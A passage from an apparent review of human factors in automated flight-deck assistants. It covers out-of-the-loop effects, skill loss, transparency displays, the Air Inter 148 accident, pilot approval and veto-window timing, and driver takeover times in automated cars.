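The benefit of automation in normal operation is well supported. The harm is less certain, because both negative results would miss the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test. The individual experiments also disagreed. One on air traffic control found no effect on any of the six measures, while others found that performance fell with every step up in automation. Tau also gives only a direction, so a designer can tell from a value of −0.34 that recovery tended to be worse with more automation, but not whether it took one second longer or thirty.

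The most useful result for design is that the harm seemed most likely when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. In EASA's terms, that boundary lies between Level 1A and Level 1B, so every Level 2 assistant is past it. Based on this research, the National Academies similarly advise that AI that improves people's understanding of events is least likely to leave them out of the loop, while AI that completes a whole function is most likely to. They add that intermediate levels of automation help somewhat, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

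Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the same trade-off in their control-room work, and they doubt that predictions based on levels of automation hold in complex workplaces. In a reply to Kaber, they agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. They want models that also include teamwork and trust.

The difference has several plausible explanations. A control room has a crew, alarms and written procedures, and a colleague may notice what one operator has missed. Experiments often isolate one person and one automated task, which makes an effect easier to detect but removes those protections. The kind of failure may also contribute. Onnasch and colleagues measured recovery after a complete breakdown, when the operator had to do the task by hand, whereas automation in a plant may fail partly and leave the crew with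 other equipment. The trade-off may also exist in control rooms but be too small or variable to show up in a few studies.

A lone pilot has an experienced operator's training and procedures, as a control-room crew does, but like an isolated participant in an experiment, she has no colleague to catch what she misses. The control-room results should therefore give designers of single-pilot aircraft little reassurance.

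Research on cars suggests that another explanation may be what people do with the attention that automation frees. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and distance, so drivers must still watch the road, but a highly automated car allows them to look away. For partial automation, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found poorly balanced workload while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

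This matters for assistants on the flight deck because their purpose is to free the pilot for other work. A pilot who uses the time to plan the descent is doing what the designer intended, but is also paying less attention to the assistant. Other recent work still relies on the trade-off. Johnson (2025), in a conference paper on human-centred industry, cites the 2014 meta-analysis as showing clear trade-offs. That is a reasonable working assumption for a designer, but it is a stronger claim than the data support.

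### Skills that fade with disuse

Out-of-the-loop effects can appear within a single flight. Loss of skill takes longer and is easier to overlook, because performance stays good as long as the assistant works. Fitts's 1951 report warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual control, and that those who routinely used automatic landing equipment might lose the skill of landing by hand.

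Bainbridge explains how operators lose skill under automation. An experienced process operator reaches a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Without practice, judgement of how far and when to move a control is among the first skills lost, so an expert who has only monitored for years may behave like a beginner. The expert then can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often.

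The checklist assistant could cause this problem. If it ran the routine items for years, the pilot would do the whole drill alone only when the assistant failed or she overrode it. The Cranfield assistant switched off if the pilot refused one step, so a pilot who doubted she could finish alone would have a reason to let a questionable step pass.

One remedy is regular practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to cover general strategies as well as specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training. An airline that buys an assistant partly to save money on crews may be reluctant to pay for that training.

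The National Academies cite research in which alternating between manual and automated operation improved people's engagement and helped them retain skills. Designers using this approach must decide whether the system or the operator makes the switch. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level of automation, for example when it detects a drop in the operator's performance. In adaptable automation, the operator changes the level and so can prepare for the change. The few studies comparing the two have generally favoured letting the operator choose, although a busy operator may not have time to do so.

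Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let the computer assign most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. An assistant that takes over tasks when the operator gets busy, as in a crisis, may therefore do so just when the operator most wants to keep them.

*The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026), a position paper on education, reviews recent studies of generative AI in other kinds of work. In four experiments with 3,562 participants, working with AI improved people's immediate professional output, but the gains did not consistently carry over when they later worked alone. In a field experiment in mathematics, unrestricted access to AI improved assisted performance but reduced unaided performance in the short term. An AI tutor with limits designed with teachers' input largely prevented the decline in unaided performance.

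These studies mainly concern learning, and Trifonov and Levit distinguish skills that people never acquired from skills they lost. A captain with thousands of flying hours risks losing skills, while a new pilot who trains with an assistant from the start may never acquire them. The classroom results are more relevant to the new pilot. Bainbridge had the same worry about process plants, where former manual operators supervised the automation with skills their successors would not have.

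Trifonov and Levit propose that designers allocate tasks both to preserve people's abilities and to help human and machine perform well together now. In the diversion table, designers would mark the subtasks that the pilot must still be able to do alone, and arrange for her to practise them. On a quiet flight, the assistant could ask her to rank the alternative airports before displaying its own list. In a real diversion with little fuel, it should show the list at once.

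## How the assistant shows what it is doing and when

An operator can't override an action she hasn't noticed, so she has less authority in practice when the designer leaves the assistant's actions off the display or puts them where she is unlikely to look.

### What the operator needs to know

In the diversion example, fog has closed the destination and the assistant is loading a route to another airport. The pilot needs to know what the assistant is doing (loading the route), why (this airport has the longest runway within range), and what it will do next and when (for example, turn left 40 seconds after she activates the route). An indication of confidence also helps, such as a note that the weather report behind the choice is 50 minutes old. Finally, she needs to know what the assistant has left for her to do, which here is getting the clearance. The Cranfield display did not make this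 last item clear.

A message can contain all of this and still be useless. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. The recommendation may change so often that the controller can't act on it, or take so long to understand that she could have worked out the order herself. If this keeps happening, she may start to ignore the assistant or accept its recommendations without understanding them.

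A common cause of the first problem is a threshold. Larwood and colleagues describe a light that is green above 50% and red below it, so a value hovering around 50% makes it flicker. The usual remedy is hysteresis, setting one threshold for turning green and a lower one for turning red. A diversion assistant could similarly keep its first choice of airport until another was clearly better. The light is an illustration, not an experiment, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

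### Chen's three levels

In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory organize this information into a three-level model of transparency. Transparency is how fully the assistant shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing.

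Level 1 covers the assistant's current actions and goals. In the diversion, these are the route it is loading and the chosen airport. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the limits it considered, such as fuel and runway length. Level 3 adds its predictions and how certain they are, such as the fuel left at landing and the chance that the fog will spread.

Experimenters usually make the levels cumulative, so a Level 3 display also contains Levels 1 and 2. This makes sense for most purposes, because a reason means little to someone who doesn't know which action it explains. But the levels are not ordered by urgency, and a pilot whose aircraft is heading for a mountain needs the Level 3 information first.

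The model also does not specify how much of each level to present, when to present it, or whether to do so visually or by sound. The 2014 version has no separate level for the tasks left to the human. Chen and colleagues revised the model in 2018 to cover communication in both directions, and information about those tasks fits more naturally in the revised version.

### Air Inter 148 and mode confusion

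Mode confusion happens when an operator believes the automation is in one mode but it is in another, so a normal input has an unexpected result. A well-known example is Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg on the night of 20 January 1992. While descending in cloud, it hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles from the runway, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes how the pilots set a descent on the autopilot's control panel. The same knob set an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode and a rate of descent in vertical speed mode, which the window displayed in hundreds of feet per minute. The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have appeared as "3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared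 as "33".

The digits were three times as large as the letters identifying the mode. The button that changed the mode was some distance from the knob, while an identical button right beside the knob changed the altitude units to metres.

The autopilot flew the aircraft down at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the 800 or so that the approach required. The descent lasted just under a minute before impact. During that time the vertical speed needle reached the end of its scale at 2,000 feet per minute and turned amber, and the nose was unusually low.

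Other parts of the display looked normal. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guides the pilot, was centred because the autopilot was following its target exactly. The main flight display showed the selected heading, altitude and speed, but had no place for the selected rate or angle of descent. The pilots were also busy lining up with the approach track, because the controller's radar guidance had left them to one side of it. The captain noticed 28 seconds before impact that the aircraft was going too fast, but he extended the airbrakes without asking why.

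The investigators could not identify a scenario "with any certainty", although the accident is usually labelled "mode confusion". They considered two explanations "quite probable". In the first, the captain believed he was in angle mode, either because he forgot to change modes or because he pressed the metres button by mistake. In the second, he knew he was in vertical speed mode but set "33" mechanically because he remembered the number from his briefing. Only the first is mode confusion in the strict sense. The investigators thought a fault in the control panel was unlikely but could not rule it out.

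The recorders had stored neither the mode nor the selected value, so the investigators inferred both from the aircraft's motion. This autopilot starts to ease the descent as it approaches its target, which shows up as a small jolt in the elevator data. The jolt came at about 2,250 feet per minute, which matched simulations of vertical speed mode, whereas simulations of angle mode put it at about 1,960. Even the steepest angle the pilots could select would have produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The investigators therefore concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, but they could not determine from such calculations what the captain believed.

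The investigators were more certain that neither pilot recognised the steep descent, which was part of every explanation they kept. The report attributes this partly to the displays, but also to missing call-outs and height checks, a sudden rise in workload, and the pilots' attention to the aircraft's sideways position. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61.

During certification, observers recorded 97 crew errors over 50 test flights and 20 simulator flights, but found no misunderstanding of the autopilot modes that they could trace to the flight deck's design. Later incident reports suggested that crews made this kind of error, and failed to notice it for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. An error that rare had almost no chance of appearing in 70 flights. For the same reason, a few successful trials of an assistant are little evidence of whether pilots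 will misread it in service.

The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (2022), a chapter of the accident report, asked Airbus to show the target rate or angle on the main flight display and to label it on the control panel in unambiguous units. These are Level 1 changes. The commission also wanted a study of how to show the aircraft's vertical path and the terrain, because the navigation screen gave a detailed map from above but no view from the side. Such a display would add Level 3 information, since the pilots could see where the descent was taking them. A statement of the autopilot's reasons would probably have helped less, because the autopilot was simply descending at the selected rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

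### Screens, tones, voices and moving controls

The Strasbourg displays contained enough information to reveal the error, but the pilots had to look at and interpret it. Other channels can reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere, but they interrupt what the pilot is doing.

| Channel | What it interrupts | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Little until the operator looks, then whatever else she was watching | The current state while it stays on screen; earlier actions only if there is a log |
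| Tone | Her train of thought, briefly | Nothing, unless a written message comes with it |
| Speech | Radio calls and conversation, for as long as it lasts | Only what she remembers |
| Moving control | Little, if her hand is already on it | Its present position, but not when or why it moved |

Changes on a display are easy to miss even when they are designed to attract attention. On the A320, a box appeared for ten seconds around the name of a new autopilot mode. A pilot looking at the middle of the main flight display could notice the box appear, but had to look within about two degrees of the letters to read them. A pilot studying the navigation screen could miss the box entirely. After the box disappeared, the mode name stayed on the display, but nothing showed that the mode had just changed.

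Moving controls can inform a pilot by touch. The A320's thrust levers stay still while the automatic system changes the engine power, so they gave the captain at Strasbourg no such cue. Investigators nevertheless thought that moving levers would have made very little difference. The levers would have moved in the direction the captain expected and stopped only about a fifth of their range from where he expected, and touch is better at showing movement than at showing a small error in position.

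Operators can hear a spoken alert without looking at a display, but it has to come early enough for them to act. Air Inter had set its aircraft to call out heights only from 200 feet down, and the call of "two hundred" came a second before impact. A call at 400 feet would have come three or four seconds before impact, which would still have been too late.

The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when terrain is dangerously close. In a simulation, the first useful alarm came about 18 seconds before impact. Crews took five or six seconds on average to react, and the aircraft would have needed about seven more to stop descending. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism report warns against concluding from these figures that the alarm would have saved the flight, because pilots who are sure of their position sometimes dismiss an alarm as false. At one major airline,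 crews continued the approach after 60% of about 300 alarms.

An operator who hears the assistant speak at every step has less reason to listen when a message is important, which supports the Cranfield team's advice to keep speech for important information. Spoken messages should also appear on a screen so the operator can reread them, and a log can help a pilot who was busy on the radio when a message came.

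### An Army experiment with adaptive automation

Adaptive automation, in which the system itself changes how much it does, can keep the operator's workload within a suitable range. Sensors and software track signals such as heart rate, pupil size, gaze and task demands, and a model uses them to estimate workload. The system takes over a task when the estimate is too high and gives one back when it is too low.

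Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested two choices in such a system: how much it shows the operator, and whether the operator has to agree before a task passes from one to the other. The participants were 24 qualified US Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flight hours. They did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: pressing buttons when lights came on, answering radio messages addressed to their own callsign, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and moving fuel between tanks to hold a set level.

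Real workload signals are noisy and vary from person to person, so the team instead calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of task demands. The software read upcoming events from the scenario file, which let it project the score five seconds ahead. When the score crossed an upper limit, the software picked the task whose removal should help most. It performed the tasks imperfectly by design, scoring about 80% on three of them and 85% on the joystick task.

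The transparent display had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change, and let the aviator adjust some of the system's decision rules. The opaque display left out the panel but kept the switches for automating each task. In a voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the aviator decided whether to make it, which is close to step 5 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. In a forced handover, the system itself moved the task and the aviator could not refuse. Each aviator did all four combinations of display and handover, for ten minutes each, in varied order.

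The team measured workload, situation awareness and trust, each in several ways, then combined the measures for an overall test. The table gives η², which is roughly the share of the variation a factor accounts for after setting aside other sources of variation. It measures the size of an effect but not its direction.

| Outcome | Display | Handover | Display and handover together |
|---|---|---|---|
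| Workload | 0.35 (p = 0.002) | 0.07 (p = 0.205) | 0.29 (p = 0.006) |
| Situation awareness | 0.29 (p = 0.005) | 0.58 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 (p = 0.012) |
| Trust | 0.11 (p = 0.098) | 0.34 (p = 0.002) | 0.10 (p = 0.131) |

Vogl and colleagues expected the transparent display to reduce workload but concluded that it raised workload. They also concluded that the opaque display was better for situation awareness and that voluntary handover improved understanding and trust. They ranked the opaque display with voluntary handover best overall and the transparent display with forced handover worst. They advise designers to make the opaque display with voluntary handover the default, show more information on request or in quieter phases, and keep forced handovers for emergencies.

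Some of these conclusions do not fit the averages in the same report. The team put a minus sign in front of performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. The table below removes those signs, and higher is better in every row except self-rated workload and time spent looking at the automated fuel task.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
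|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lights score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Understanding | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Foreseeing | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking at automated fuel task (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

On these figures, the aviators multitasked better with the transparent display and did slightly better on the lights. These were the only two workload measures on which the displays differed significantly (partial η² of 0.92 and 0.46), but Vogl and colleagues cite both as evidence that transparency made things worse. Either the signs in the table are wrong or the conclusion should be reversed. The aviators' own workload ratings, which don't have this sign problem, did not differ significantly between the displays.

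The situation awareness results have a similar problem. The software paused at intervals so that the aviators could answer questions about the state of the tasks. They understood more with the opaque display, as the team concluded, but their answers about what would happen next were much better with the transparent one (partial η² of 0.62). The finding that transparency raises workload and the ranking of the two voluntary conditions are therefore too uncertain to base a design on.

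The case for voluntary handover is stronger, because the averages and the conclusions agree. Understanding was higher with voluntary handover under both displays (partial η² of 0.63), and so was the radio score (0.65). Some of the gain in understanding may come from the questions, though, because one was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who flipped the switches themselves would remember that better. Perception, the most basic part of situation awareness, was somewhat better with forced handover.

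The trust result is based mainly on where the aviators looked. The team treated less time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of more trust. Of the individual tasks, only the fuel task showed a significant difference, and answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Looking less at the automation is good only if the automation is right. Because the software scored around 80%, some of the extra watching under forced handover may have been justified.

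A desktop test can show how people divide their attention among several screen tasks, and experienced aviators are better participants for this than students. The results apply less well to an assistant that moves a fuel switch. The aviators faced no danger or motion, each condition lasted ten minutes, and the software had access to upcoming events in its own script. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and limited realism, and want tests in better simulators and real aircraft. More importantly for an override, the handovers concerned who did a routine task, so the experiment did not test whether an aviator would catch and stop a single dangerous action.

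### When more information helps

Most other experiments support transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 of them in *Agent transparency, situation awareness, mental workload, and operator performance* (2024). They found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had built the information into the main display.

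Mercado and colleagues tested Chen's levels in 2016 by having 30 people choose between plans an agent proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. Performance and trust rose as the display added levels, but workload did not. In a related task, Gegoff and colleagues (2024) found that more transparent advice led to faster and more accurate decisions and lower reported workload. Transparency also made people less likely to reject good advice from an unreliable aid, but it did not stop them from accepting bad advice from an aid that was usually right. The second error is more worrying for an assistant that rarely fails.

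Vogl and colleagues cite both the 2024 review and Gegoff's experiment when they warn that an extra panel may take up more attention than it frees. The risk is real, but both publications reported benefits overall. If the Army averages are right and the conclusion is reversed, there may also be little disagreement among the studies.

If transparency did raise workload in the Army test, the kind of information shown is a plausible reason. In the experiments with proposed plans, people had one main decision to make and the display explained the options. The Army panel mostly described the aviator's own workload, on a separate part of the screen, while four other tasks needed attention. It didn't help the aviator answer the radio or balance the fuel. The amount of information alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect on workload. A weather time printed beside the proposed airport may save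 the pilot a search, whereas a graph of her workload gives her something else to watch.

Even the opaque display showed the aviators which tasks were automated and, with voluntary handover, what the system proposed to change. In Chen's terms, they kept much of Level 1 but lost the system's reasons and forecast. The team's conclusions, even if correct, therefore don't support hiding what an assistant is doing.

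Timing also matters, because an explanation of the diversion is useful to a pilot while she is choosing an airport but distracting when she is turning onto final approach. Vogl and colleagues recommend giving information on request, which would let her ask when she has time, but they did not test this. It also depends on the operator knowing that she has something to ask about. The Strasbourg pilots thought their descent was normal and would have had no reason to open an explanation of it.

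It is reasonable for the display to always show the assistant's current action, its next action and when that will happen, and anything the operator has to do herself. Low confidence or a forecast of danger should also appear automatically. The operator can call up reasons and detailed forecasts. The Air Inter accident and the experiments with proposed plans are both consistent with this arrangement, but none of these studies compared it with a display that shows everything all the time.

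## Approval, countdowns and the time needed to step in

Once the display shows that the assistant is about to cut the fuel to engine 2, the assistant can wait for the pilot's answer, wait for a fixed time, or act immediately. This choice determines what happens if the pilot doesn't respond and how long she has to discover that engine 2 is the healthy one.

### Three ways to begin an action

In 1991, NASA researcher Charles Billings described how a pilot might manage automation by consent or by exception. Management by consent requires the pilot's prior approval. Under management by exception, the automation can start on its own, and the pilot steps in if she objects. Management by exception includes both an assistant that allows a veto window before acting and one that acts at once and reports afterwards.

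| | Prior approval | Veto window | Act, then report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's work when the assistant is right | Check and answer | Check | Read the report |
| Pilot's work when it is wrong | Refuse, or do nothing | Object in time | Find the error and undo it |
| Delay | Until she answers | The length of the window | None |
| Effect of silence | The action does not happen | The action goes ahead | The action stands |

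Prior approval requires the pilot's attention for every action, including the many that are right. Suppose a checklist has twelve items and she needs four seconds to check and approve each. She spends 48 seconds on approvals while also flying, and the assistant may wait much longer if she is busy. With a ten-second veto window for each item, she doesn't have to press anything, but the list takes at least two minutes and she still has to check every item to catch mistakes. A "go ahead now" button would remove much of the waiting.

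An assistant that acts at once saves that time and leaves the checking until later, which suits reversible actions and some urgent ones.

A pilot who doesn't respond may agree, be busy or have missed the message, so the designer should ask which outcome is safer if the pilot never sees it. When an engine has a slowly developing oil problem, leaving the fuel on is safer than cutting it off. If the cabin is losing pressure, staying at altitude may be more dangerous than descending.

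### When pilots approve what they have not understood

Billings argued that a pilot can't command an operation without being involved in it, and can't be involved without being informed. By that standard, an approval is a safeguard only if the pilot knows what she is approving. Billings called his approach human-centred automation, and the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) adopted his definition.

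In a survey by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent, where automation acts only with the pilot's approval, mainly because it kept them in control. When time was short, workload was high or the task was not very critical, their preference shifted towards management by exception, where automation can act without prior approval. But pilots are least able to check what the automation does by itself when time is short or workload is high.

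Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, examined whether pilots could detect a bad proposal. Thirty pilots each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions, and each descent contained a different conflict. Some were goal conflicts, in which the instruction itself made no sense, such as an order to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. Others were implementation conflicts, in which the instruction was reasonable but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or carried out the instruction in an undesirable way.

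The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. For example, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for the descent when the pilot selects a different runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land in the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller expects the pilot to keep those limits, and a pilot who doesn't expect the deletion has no reason to check for it.

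Pilots who loaded instructions automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to catch the impossible descent. When the aircraft then climbed, some tried to troubleshoot an autopilot that was working correctly.

In a dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control also made detection worse. Low trust in the automation had the same effect, which is surprising because you would expect a distrustful pilot to check more.

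These results weaken the case for prior approval but don't remove it. If a pilot misses the request altogether, the assistant doesn't act, whereas with a veto window it would. But a pilot who sees "Change to runway 27 left?" and presses "yes" has approved only the changes she thought of. The assistant should list everything that will change, including side effects such as the deleted altitude limits.

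### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

Suppose the assistant has confused the engines and starts a ten-second countdown to cut the fuel to the healthy one. In that time, the pilot has to notice the countdown, understand from the engine instruments that the choice is wrong, decide to refuse, and press the right button. If the pilot fails at any step, the assistant cuts the fuel to the working engine. The Air Inter crew never realised that their descent was too steep, whereas the pilot monitoring on the ATR 72 noticed and understood the error but did not stop it in time.

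Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, found that deciding whether to step in can be the hardest part of an intervention, though it may look easy. They studied a proposed form of air traffic control in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher worked through imagined incidents on static radar pictures, using draft rules for the future system. In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and its altitude reporting just after starting a climb, near a stream of rush-hour traffic.

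One controller wanted to control all the incoming aircraft at once. Others objected that this would overload the controllers and waste airspace. They considered controlling only the nearest aircraft, but thought that mixing controlled and uncontrolled traffic could make matters worse. A general warning to pilots seemed of little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

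Dekker and Woods describe deciding when to intervene as a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify doing so and must restrict many aircraft, some of them unnecessarily. If she waits for evidence, she may understand the problem only when it is too late to solve it. Experience may not help much, because an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed.

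An alarm at a fixed threshold only moves the decision into the software, which may sound the alarm too early or too late. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine signal that a situation is becoming harder for it to handle, so that the human can start investigating before the machine stops handling it. Their exercise had few participants and no time limit, so it shows how the dilemma arises but can't show how often controllers would choose badly. A pilot facing a countdown has a simpler choice, but a similar problem arises if refusing one step means losing the assistant's help with all the others.

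### A simple model of the veto window

The chance of a timely override is a product of two chances:

chance of a timely override = chance of noticing × chance that the remaining steps fit the window

The second chance applies only to operators who have noticed the countdown. In an invented example, 90% of pilots notice it as soon as it starts and the rest never do. Those who notice need a median of 6 seconds to understand, decide and act. Their times follow a lognormal distribution (the logarithms of the times form a bell curve), so a few pilots take much longer than the rest. With a log standard deviation of 0.6, about two-thirds of those who notice need between 3.3 and 10.9 seconds.

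For a ten-second window, ln(10/6)/0.6 is about 0.85. A standard bell curve has 80% of its area below that point, and 90% of 80% is 72%. The table repeats the calculation for other windows and for pilots who notice less or more often.

| Window | 50% notice | 90% notice | 99% notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 19% | 34% | 38% |
| 10 seconds | 40% | 72% | 79% |
| 20 seconds | 49% | 88% | 97% |
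| 60 seconds | 50% | 90% | 99% |

If 90% of operators notice the countdown, extending the window from 5 to 10 seconds more than doubles the chance of a timely override. Extending it from 20 to 60 seconds adds only two percentage points, because almost everyone who notices has acted by 20 seconds. The chance cannot exceed 90% at any window length. A designer who already allows 20 seconds would gain far more by making the countdown harder to miss than by extending the window.

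The mean response time is also a poor basis for the window. Here it is 7.2 seconds, which is longer than the median because of a few slow responses. A 7.2-second window gives only a 56% chance of a timely override. To include 95% of those who notice, the window has to be about 16 seconds.

The model leaves out the possibility that real pilots may notice the countdown partway through. If a pilot first notices a ten-second countdown with five seconds left, her chance of finishing the remaining steps in time falls from 80% to 38%. Her chances in busy moments are worse than the averages suggest, because the same radio call can delay her noticing the countdown and slow every step after that. The model also measures only whether an override is in time, so quickly stopping a correct action counts as a success.

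The Cranfield assistant's delays of 5 to 10 seconds fall in the steepest part of this table, where a few seconds either way could matter a great deal. A designer should therefore measure both chances before choosing a delay. Nobody measured the inputs, so the table doesn't show that the pilots would have missed a third or two-thirds of the assistant's errors.

### Takeover times measured in cars

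Researchers have measured the time needed to step in far more often in cars than in aircraft. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until it issues a takeover request, and the researchers record when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. A takeover request differs from a countdown with a veto because the car is giving up control, whereas the assistant will proceed unless the operator stops it. The times are therefore better evidence of how much people vary than of how many seconds a pilot needs.

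Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers, such as leaving a motorway. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator at 70 mph watched the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton want designers to accommodate the full range of takeover times instead of the mean or median. They warn that a lead time taken from emergency experiments, such as seven seconds, could make drivers brake harshly or swerve unnecessarily.

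Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. The standard deviation measures variation between these averages, so it understates how much individual drivers differ. Drivers varied more in conditions with a longer average (r = 0.82).

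Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, against less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request by sound or vibration, against a visual one only | 1.41 seconds faster |
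| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, type of request and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each. The first row shows that drivers take longer when they have more time. They may check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so takeover time reflects motivation as well as ability. The model above uses the same distribution for every window, so it doesn't account for this. With a five-second countdown, pilots would probably hurry and do better than 34%, but they would also check less. Some driving studies found that short time budgets produced quick but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering.

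The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, makes people look faster than they are. In the model's terms, the experiments mostly measure the second chance and omit part of the first. A designer who sets a time window from these averages alone is assuming that everyone will notice.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) wrongly treats the 2.72 seconds as the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely. The figure is an average of averages, and Zhang and colleagues say that their data can't establish a safe time budget. In the same paper's tests of two real cars, the cars asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds, on average, before they drifted out of their lanes. Almost nobody who relied on the request could have responded in time, so drivers had to notice the drift themselves.

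Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed time budget suits all drivers and situations. They found that takeover times are typically skewed by a minority of slow drivers, and that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. More time improves the outcome only up to a point, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. This approach is promising but, as they acknowledge, it needs more testing, and a bad prediction would give the slowest drivers too little time.

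### Control returns before understanding

A driver can put her hands on the wheel without knowing why she needs to. Reaching for a control is a practised movement that varies little, but to understand the situation she has to look around, find the hazard and work out what it will do. In one simulator experiment, researchers grouped drivers by how they had divided their gaze between the road and another task. In an emergency, the high-risk group reacted later and more often did the wrong thing, but got ready to use the controls as quickly as the other drivers.

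*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) distinguishes the time drivers take to react from the time they then need to get the situation under control. Thirty drivers faced 18 combinations of visibility, distance to the car ahead and how that car changed speed. Their first reaction took 3.12 seconds on average, and none of the three factors changed it significantly. The time they then needed to gain control depended on the distance and on how the car ahead changed speed. First reaction time alone would therefore not have shown a designer which situations were more difficult.

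The extra time may still not be enough. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing more to avoid a collision. Counting the brake press as a successful takeover would hide this failure.

Drivers on real roads show a similar delay between taking control and becoming safer. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using production cars with driver assistance, and reviewed 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, drivers had started to act before the assistance switched off.

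In 2,031 of these events, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, meaning the time left before the cars would collide if both kept their speeds. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after they took over.

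The danger can peak after the override, so a window that ends when the operator touches the control is too short. The later peak doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because a car that is closing on another will keep closing until the brakes have slowed it enough, whoever is in control. The recordings also include only drivers who took over, so they can't show how many others should have taken over but never noticed the need.

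### Watching an assistant that is usually right

Vigilance decline is the tendency to miss more signals the longer a person watches for something rare. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention is an example. Complacency, by contrast, is checking an automated system too little because it has worked so far. It can affect an operator who is alert and busy, because she attends to the tasks that seem to need it.

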